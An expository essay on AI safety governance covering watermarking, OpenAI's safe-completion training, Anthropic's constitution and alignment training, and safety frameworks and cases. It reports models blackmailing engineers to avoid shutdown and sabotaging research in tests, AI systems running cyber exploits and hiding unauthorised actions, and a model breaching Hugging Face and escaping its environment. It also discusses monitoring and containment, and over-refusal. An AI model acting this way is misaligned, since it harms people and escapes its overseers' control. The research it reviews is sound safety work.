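The test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the four detected originals scored between 0.520 and 0.527, barely above the threshold of 0.52. With a threshold of 0.51, the detector would have found the same four originals and four of the rewritten versions, although it might have flagged more human text. Five prompts are too few to determine the right threshold. OpenAI's own figure of 17% after moderate editing is better evidence for the same conclusion.

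Nemecek and colleagues propose a three-layer remedy. A shared library of tests would measure how well each watermark survives changes such as translation or image compression. Independent auditors would check companies' systems without seeing their secrets. Regulators would then enforce the standards.

Part of their complaint is out of date, because they were writing about a period when companies mostly marked content by choice, and European law now requires it. OpenAI has also published unflattering results, which it would be unlikely to do if the watermark were only for show. But its detector is not open to the public, and the company says it marks text to comply with the law. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* likewise finds that Anthropic's policy is narrower than news coverage suggested.

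The remedy would make it much harder to get credit for a watermark that doesn't work, but it wouldn't establish what a working watermark is for. Even a certified watermark would do little against fraudsters, who can use models that don't add one. According to Fábrega and colleagues, users can easily remove any existing watermark for openly released models.

### Counting AI content instead of catching it

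Susser and colleagues accept most of the criticism but draw a different conclusion. They think both legislators and critics have treated watermarks as a forensic tool for deciding whether AI made a particular item. They would instead use watermarks to measure how much AI content circulates in a whole "ecosystem", such as a music service or a university. They compare this to wastewater testing, which lets health officials track a disease through a town without testing each resident.

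This aim requires much less of the technology. A weak signal is enough if the sample is large, as in the example of the 10,000 essays. People also have less reason to remove a mark if nobody will punish them for it. The detector can stay private, because a platform or a university can run it and publish only the total.

Susser and colleagues discuss two cases. A music service could measure the share of AI songs in each genre and use the results when deciding how to recommend songs and pay artists. The preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not been peer reviewed, because of a surge of AI-written submissions. It judged the scale of the problem by rougher methods than watermarking, which could have given it better figures.

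This goal may be better, or it may merely suit a tool people already had. The paper explicitly starts from the tool and seeks a question that is "a better fit for the kind of statistical evidence they offer". A purpose proposed in August 2026 can't show that legislators knew what they wanted in 2023, but it can still be a good one. By the four-part test, this goal is more complete than most of the 14 provider mandates because it specifies a problem and a user, and the arXiv case shows a decision that could depend on the result.

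It lacks a success criterion, and it needs one because its estimates depend on how much people edit the text. The estimate of 10% for the university depended on a detector that caught 60% of AI essays. If heavy editing by students cut that to 17%, the same 700 flags would mean that AI wrote about 38% of the essays. Susser and colleagues say that watermark detection is largely calibrated "by construction", because the same system inserts and detects the mark. That is true of unedited text, but a watermark's designers don't control how much people edit afterwards. A trend over several years would be more reliable than a single figure if editing habits stayed much the same.

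A suitable criterion would compare the estimate with an independent one. The university could anonymously survey a random sample of students about how they wrote their essays. If the watermark detector gave an estimate of 10% and the survey gave 35%, the university would know not to rely on the detector alone.

The count also misses AI text that was never marked. Susser and colleagues reply that a few large companies produce most AI content, so their cooperation would be enough. But OpenAI marks ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, so a count at an American university would be much too low. The organisation that holds the content may also not want to know how much of it is AI-generated. For example, a music service might save money on licences if AI songs replaced human ones, and it would be the only party with a complete sample.

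Susser and colleagues warn that watermarks could breed complacency, because they give policymakers an easy way to look responsive without settling how to regulate AI content. Nemecek and colleagues have a similar concern, and the two papers differ mainly in what they would change. One proposes strengthening the watermark until it can support accountability, and the other proposes choosing an aim that a weak watermark can serve. The second approach is more realistic for text, since no standard can create choices of wording where the subject allows none. Pictures and audio have much more room for a strong watermark, so shared durability tests make more sense for them.

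OpenAI's decision to give its text detector only to approved researchers happens to suit measurement much better than informing readers. Those researchers would still need a representative sample of what people post or submit, which the EU's marking duty doesn't provide because it falls on the companies that generate the text.

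## Changing the target of safety training from refusal to harm

OpenAI changed the target of its safety training with GPT-5, released in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the new method, which judges a model by what its answer would let someone do. A safe completion helps as far as the safety policy allows, so the model no longer has to choose between complying in full and refusing.

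### Two requests for the same information

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request about fireworks. A user asked OpenAI's earlier model o3 for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The request read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full, with a list of components. When asked more bluntly for the same information, o3 refused in one sentence.

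OpenAI had trained o3 to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and in this case its decision depended on how the request was worded. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such training teaches a model when to refuse but little about what makes an output unsafe. It works for openly malicious requests but badly for dual-use requests, whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful ends. For dual-use requests, policy writers had to choose between refusing every question about, for example, virology and allowing some dangerous answers.

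OpenAI therefore rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused requests for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, and requests that looked too much like them. The new threshold is "meaningful facilitation", which means an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Graders consider whether the answer gives step-by-step guidance, helps with troubleshooting, discloses sensitive data or supplies ideas. A user who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a usable plan. The shopkeeper who asks how shoplifters operate would presumably get an answer too.

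This goal is much more definite than "harmless" because it describes a change in what a person is able to do. The policy still has one rule about the request itself. If a user says they intend to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. That rule is easy to defend, but it needs a different justification, since by OpenAI's own threshold the general information would not help the user much.

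### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request with the relevant policy attached, reasons about the policy in writing, and answers. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. OpenAI had already trained o3 this way, but only to comply or refuse. The new examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives.

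The second stage is reinforcement learning, and most of the change is here. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. One gives a safety score, s, which is 1 for an answer that complies with the policy, 0 for a serious violation, and something in between for a minor one. The other gives a helpfulness score, h. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider interests with a clear explanation and useful alternatives. The reward is

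r = h·s.

The following table illustrates this with made-up scores. The last column shows the result if OpenAI averaged the two scores instead.

| Answer | h | s | r = h·s | Average of h and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Limited safe answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Full unsafe answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Averaging the scores would give a bare refusal about two thirds as much reward as the limited answer, and a dangerous answer almost as much as the refusal. Multiplying them gives the dangerous answer nothing and the refusal very little. This removes the incentive for stock refusals that Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022.

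Under this formula, a model could still gain by breaking the policy slightly to help more. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.8 earns 0.8, which is more than the limited safe answer earns. How often a model would break the policy this way depends on how much the safety model lowers the score for minor violations. Both scores come from models, so Goodhart's law still applies to them.

### What OpenAI tested

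Comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, could not establish whether the new training worked, because the two models differ in many other ways. Yuan and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled comparison between two models, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Both used a set-up like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data.

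They ran both pairs on about 9,000 safety-related requests sampled from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit behaviour, and collected four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the requests into benign, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each answer was safe under the policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on other requests. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. In the production pair, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

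The full-point gain on malicious requests is weak evidence that the model became more helpful. The rating scale gives a bare refusal a 1 and an answer that offers safety education a 2, so a model can gain a point by adding a paragraph about the risks, even though someone asking how to commit a burglary would not find that paragraph helpful.

Human ratings are a useful check here. Yuan and colleagues asked outside reviewers to compare pairs of answers to 2,000 of the requests, all on illicit topics. Three to five people compared each pair. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and judged safety for themselves.

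| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 0.87 | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 0.90 | 53% |
| o3 | 0.85 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. Yuan and colleagues describe the controlled pair as matched on safety, which is fair given a difference of 0.03. The difference in helpfulness is much larger. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to the model with the new training a third less often in the controlled pair and half as often in the production pair.

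The new training had one drawback in the controlled pair, where safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues mention this in a footnote and say the extra failures were probably less severe. They may be right, but refusal was easiest to justify for these requests. A model trained to find something useful to say to everyone will sometimes say too much to someone it should have refused.

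In a separate rating, a model judged how harmful each unsafe answer was without seeing the policy. Unsafe answers from models trained on safe completions tended to be less harmful. The clearest figures are for 620 requests related to biological risk, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were rated as moderate or high harm (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers to these requests, so its advantage across all answers was larger than these percentages suggest.

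However, that comparison is between production models. In the controlled pair, safe completions made the biology answers about half a point more helpful but no safer, so something else about GPT-5 must explain at least part of its better safety on these requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also makes it hard to isolate the effect of safe completions. It compares GPT-5's faster version with GPT-4o on a new set of realistic conversations. The newer model gave significantly fewer unsafe answers about illicit behaviour, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions, but it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI notes that o4-mini had a similar score on hate speech, and that its researchers judged the sexual content violations to be of low severity. The two models differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence that safe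 completions caused either the improvement or the declines.

OpenAI built the new set because its recent models scored almost perfectly on the old one, which could no longer detect progress. It planned to stop publishing the old results. This is good practice, but the new set still measures only whether an answer was "not unsafe", so a model could pass by refusing. OpenAI understands this problem, since *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its shorter account for the public, says that a model can be safe if it refuses everything.

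### From a safe answer to less harm

These tests did not measure real-world harm and were not designed to. Whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier" depends on what a person can do after reading it, but the graders saw only the answer. They had to guess whether a burglar or a bomb-maker would find it useful, and what else that person could have found online.

The guess is especially difficult in biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking as highly capable in that area as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A grader could therefore hardly know whether a particular answer would give such help.

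A direct test would resemble the RAND exercise, in which teams planned an attack with or without a language model. Researchers could give one group a refusal-trained model, another a model trained on safe completions, and a third only a search engine, then have experts compare the plans. For less dangerous subjects, a developer could follow accounts to see whether people who received a limited answer gave up, rephrased the request or collected the missing details one at a time. The helpfulness result has a similar gap, because the reviewers judged which answers to other people's questions looked more useful and could not tell whether the shopkeeper's losses fell.

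### What outsiders found

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. The three versions are requests for the same kind of help at the same level of detail, so a change in a model's behaviour should reflect the change in intent. Each dual-use request also has four paraphrases.

A grading model judged 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for answers that simply did what the user asked. This is their most awkward finding for OpenAI, whose training treats high-level answers as the middle option. A high-level answer can omit every step and still explain which part of a system is weakest. The safest approach was to turn the request into a safer task and give concrete help with that, which led to unsafe answers 19% of the time. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question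 partly did this by offering to draw up a checklist of questions for the supplier.

The models may have reserved high-level answers for the riskiest requests, which would make that approach look worse than it is. The grader was also unreliable on dual-use answers. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, it differed from human ratings by 0.78 on average, while people differed from one another by 0.56. Even so, 58% is far too high for a developer to assume an answer is safe because it is high-level.

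Wording still affected whether models answered safely. When Uppaal and colleagues rephrased a dual-use request without changing its meaning, models gave safe answers to every version only 53% of the time. In another 25% of cases, some versions got a safe answer and others did not, which is the fault OpenAI had set out to fix. These figures are averages over all 20 models, most of which OpenAI did not train.

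GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, 0.56 out of 1, but its average safety was comparable to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model. It was more consistent across the three versions of each task. When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the requests it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer was appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could identify the right policy and still fail to follow it.

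Safe completions were also rare when requests included pictures. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that the GPT-5 family gave them more often than the other models tested, but only 7.9% of the time on average. Some researchers would rather improve refusals than replace them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's refusals include an explanation and a constructive alternative, without changing which requests it refuses.

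### Anthropic's constitution and the cost of being unhelpful

Anthropic restated its aim in January 2026, in a document it calls a constitution. The previous version, from 2023, was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) instead explains at length what character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and why.

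The new document states that being unhelpful is never "trivially" safe, and that the risk of too much caution is as real to Anthropic as the risk of too much harm. Failing to help usually has drawbacks, but is sometimes still the better choice. The document keeps a few absolute limits, including a ban on meaningful assistance with a biological weapons attack.

This corrects a flaw in refusal rates, which didn't count any harm from refusing. It doesn't provide a threshold like OpenAI's or specify how much unhelpfulness a given reduction in risk is worth. Askell and colleagues rely more on judgement. They trace most foreseeable failures of AI models to bad values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions, and they want training to give models good values, knowledge and wisdom. That goal is coherent, but it is hard to test whether a model has met it, because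 a model can behave well in every test and still lack the values that would make it behave well elsewhere.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of harm that refusal training does not address. Anthropic had put models in fictional workplaces where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nobody in these scenarios asked for anything harmful, so the models had nothing to refuse, yet Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think the main reason was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, while the test had the model reading email and using tools on its own.

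Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples that resembled the test, but in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

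The improvement did not carry over to Anthropic's separate automated audits, which test for misbehaviour in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They noticed this example of Goodhart's law because they had kept a second measure out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

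Kutasov and colleagues got better results from a different dataset of conversations, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations matched the best result from the test-like examples, which used about 85 million, and the model also did better on an automated audit. The researchers then removed parts of the process to see which mattered. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

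Another method was to train models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on the largest such dataset reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories related to blackmail. In a smaller experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

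A more recent assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then the company had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training carried over and some did not. But Lindsey had evidence from outside the laboratory that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

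Lindsey also warns that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Someone who reads only a model's answers and written reasoning may miss a problem, so a good score on a behavioural test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### Did stating the aim make the difference?

OpenAI changed its policy, training examples and reward, and then applied these changes to a stronger model. Human reviewers preferred the safe-completion model for helpfulness by 23 percentage points in the controlled pair and by 24 points in the production pair. The margin therefore seems to come mostly from the new training rather than the stronger model.

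The controlled pair showed a modest gain in safety, mainly on dual-use requests, and none on biological risk. The large safety gains appeared when OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, so much of the improvement probably came from GPT-5's greater capability or other changes in its training. Yuan and colleagues say that safe completions suit stronger models especially well. They consider the old policy appropriate for the first version of GPT-4, which could not reason through a policy before answering.

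Stating an aim was not enough to achieve it. Bai and colleagues already wanted a "hostage negotiator" in 2022 but lacked the data to train one properly. Three years later, OpenAI had a similar aim, a way to reward a model for meeting it, and a model able to follow it.

But the reward depended on the aim, because a safety score between 0 and 1 requires some idea of what makes one answer worse than another. "Meaningful facilitation" provides that idea, at least roughly, while a rule about which requests to refuse does not. Anthropic's experiment is the closest thing to direct evidence that a written aim helps. Misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when Claude no longer revised its answers against the constitution, though some of the benefit of revision may have come from having a second draft.

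OpenAI could settle the question for its own method by training one more controlled pair of models. Both would learn from the same three kinds of answer and the same formula, but one would be scored for safety under the old policy and the other under the new policy. If outside reviewers then found the two models equally safe and equally helpful, that would show that the improvement came from the reward.

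## Safety frameworks and safety cases, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the largest AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In a framework, a company promises to put certain protections in place before going further if a model becomes able to do a certain dangerous thing. Some companies have also begun to write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. Both methods start from a claim that could turn out to be false, unlike most of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023.

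### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes level 1 as covering narrow systems such as chess programs and level 2 as covering the chatbots of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or showed a basic ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic planned to test for this after every fourfold increase in the computing power used for training.

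OpenAI followed with a safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

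By the four-part test, this was a much better promise than those of the year before, because it tied a result to a decision. But the companies could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk or in other ways, and they mostly chose capabilities. A capability threshold specifies when a company should add protections, but not how much danger may remain afterward.

### How much risk the companies accept

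Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, published the review, though the three speak only for themselves. They found that no company stated how much risk it would accept after all its protections were in place, or laid out a plan to put numbers on its risk estimates.

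OpenAI replaced its 2023 *Preparedness Framework* with a new version in April 2025. Under the new version, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The table compares both versions with two of the other frameworks in the review.

| Framework | What the company promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
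| OpenAI, December 2023 | To deploy only models rated "medium" risk or below after protections, and to develop further only those rated "high" or below | How likely a rating is to be too low |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | To make a model with a critical capability generally available only after a company body approves its safety case | How much risk an adequate safety case may leave |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | To pause development if a model needs level 3 protections and the company cannot provide them | The full standard for level 4, and the risk from highly persuasive models |
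| OpenAI, April 2025 | To deploy a model with "High" capability only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and to apply safeguards during development at "Critical" | How much reduction is sufficient |

OpenAI's 2023 framework came closest to stating an acceptable risk. Collman and colleagues give it some credit for that but think the risk it accepted was far too high, because it allowed OpenAI to keep developing a model that might help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological or chemical threat.

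Collman and colleagues' other main complaint is that companies write as if they knew what their models could do. Google DeepMind described protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm", which Collman and colleagues amend to models that *we assess to* pose such risks. Testers may fail to draw out an ability that a model has, so a framework needs to allow for dangers that tests miss. The review found no adequate allowance for them. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that this is not a good reason to leave it out, though a low estimate of the risk would be.

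Under one proposal, developers would publish numbers for the total risk, the reliability of their protections and the residual risk they accept, even if the numbers are guesses. Its supporters point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure. They expect critics to call the numbers wrong, and say that inviting such criticism is largely why developers should publish them.

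NASA's history supports the case for numerical risk estimates, though it also shows how bad they can be. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Feynman could show that the managers' figure was absurd because they had stated it, but wording such as "sufficiently minimize" gives no figure to check.

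### Measuring a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh criticizes the thresholds. Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe directly, so a company infers it from test results and assigns the model to a level. Kasirzadeh treats this as a measurement and asks whether the levels reflect the real risk and whether different evaluators would assign a model to the same level.

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh finds no rigorous justification for those figures and warns that a company could argue for higher ones to avoid stricter rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers catastrophic or "systemic" risks, which Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework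 for enterprises* describes as scenarios in which a single incident could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. California's legislators wrote very similar figures into SB 53, so a public body has now set a threshold too. These figures describe the size of a disaster, but to say how much risk is acceptable, a company would also have to say what likelihood of a disaster that size it would accept.

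Kasirzadeh also objects to the words "directly caused", which leave out harm from several models working together and indirect harm, such as an arms race between countries. The words do leave these out, but a company could hardly test each new model for its effect on an arms race, and governments are better placed to deal with such risks. Kasirzadeh's more practical concern was that safety standards might keep changing, since Anthropic had not yet specified level 4 in 2023.

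The companies have a reasonable defence, because they cannot write good tests for abilities that no model has yet shown. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that such tests were "fundamentally difficult" and that people disagreed about the threats. OpenAI expects to keep updating its governance framework as its processes and the law change. Some thresholds do go out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments' rules for advanced AI largely assumed that progress would come from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer. If that count includes all their training, the law's definition excludes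 them.

A company may also loosen a promise because keeping it has become burdensome, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that was the reason or whether the company had learned something about risk. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had removed this commitment, which no other framework contained. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer required it to pause while competitors carried on. It argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, so the new version reflects a change of strategy rather than a discovery about risk.

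### What happened when a model crossed a threshold

OpenAI's framework met its hardest test in the summer of 2026, and the results were mixed.

While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Collman and colleagues had warned that a protection can fail in this way when it depends on an estimate of the model's ability.

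The framework did affect decisions about another model, Astra. OpenAI suspected in August that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused work on the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the first of its models to reach that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release. The company also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, though this adds about 20% to the computing power they need. Its willingness to accept that increase suggests that it took its thresholds seriously. OpenAI nevertheless decided to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems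 the company was building.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments still varied in how careful they were. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly because its framework is comparatively established, and fails DeepSeek and two Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral.

### How a safety case works

A framework sets rules for many models in advance, while a safety case applies to a single decision. Its argument starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each.

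Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to pay refunds without human approval. Its managers can accept losing $20,000 to wrongful refunds during a 90-day trial, so the top claim of the safety case is that the shop will lose no more than that to the agent's wrongful refunds during the trial.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay more than 200 refunds in any 24 hours, or more than $50 for each | The payment system's settings, and failed attempts to exceed them |
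| In ordinary use, at most 1% of its refunds are wrongful | A check of 300 refunds from a realistic test, all of them correct |
| If fraudsters find a trick that works, staff will switch the agent off within 24 hours | A drill in which testers use such a trick without warning |

The agent can issue at most 18,000 refunds in 90 days. If 1% of them are wrongful, the shop loses up to 180 × $50, or $9,000. A successful trick could cost the shop another 200 × $50, or $10,000, before staff react. The total of $19,000 is just within the limit.

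If a sample of 300 refunds contains no wrongful ones, a true rate above 1% is unlikely, because the chance of finding none at a 1% rate would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in a sample of 100 would only make a rate above about 3% unlikely. Ordinary mistakes could then cost $27,000, and the safety case would fail.

Writing the argument down also shows that the calculation assumes only one successful trick. A second would raise the possible loss to $29,000, so a reviewer might ask the managers to end the trial after the first success. Even then, the case depends on whether the test refunds resembled real ones.

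The managers could easily name an acceptable loss because only money was at stake. A developer whose model might help someone build a weapon also has to state an acceptable loss in its top claim, but Collman and colleagues could not find that number in any framework.

### Lessons from oil rigs and aircraft

British nuclear plants were among the first to need safety cases. The method spread after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, so that they would have to think through its particular dangers instead of following a general list of rules.

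In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards on its list unresolved. He thought the main reason was that nearly everyone involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as a way to document that.

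The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the form of a safety case encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe and to explain away the rest. She thought analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he suggested calling them "risk cases" and making them much shorter.

AI developers are even more tempted to justify a decision they have already made, because by the time a model is ready for a safety case, the company may have spent heavily on training it and announced a release date. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming could not tell whether it was meant to support a decision.

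### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI moved towards safety cases in autumn 2026, after an AI agent escaped its training environment and the company paused work on its strongest models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

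By 18 November OpenAI had adopted safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes them as part of its process and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI keeps models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds defences against large-scale misuse when it releases them to the public.

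This timing addresses part of the Nimrod problem, because a review during training can happen before the company has promised anyone a product. The claims must also be specific enough that a test could prove them false. OpenAI says that a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which is a good claim because anyone with access can time it. It does not show that the order will come soon enough. OpenAI's monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and a person may still have to decide what to do after that. A safety case for containment would need evidence that a model could not do serious damage in that half hour, which is much harder to produce than a measurement of how quickly a job stops.

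### Should perplexity set the limit?

AI companies began to argue about a safety measure in late 2026, before anyone had adopted it. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* states the goal in its title. The suggested proxy is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ at each of N places, then

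perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave it a quarter would have a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

Three assumptions connect the proxy with the goal: that models that predict text better are more capable, that more capable models are harder to monitor, and that people lose control of models they cannot monitor.

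Pachocki (2026) had argued for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that most methods in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so people should track progress in prediction. OpenAI's own figures made this look urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of its models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, the testing organisation that published their analysis, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than counting computing power. Computing power misses improvements in efficiency, while perplexity captures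 at least those that improve pretraining.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with figures supporting the objection that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures a model's overall ability after all its training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main scores.

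| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A lower loss means better prediction, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, which a safety limit requires.

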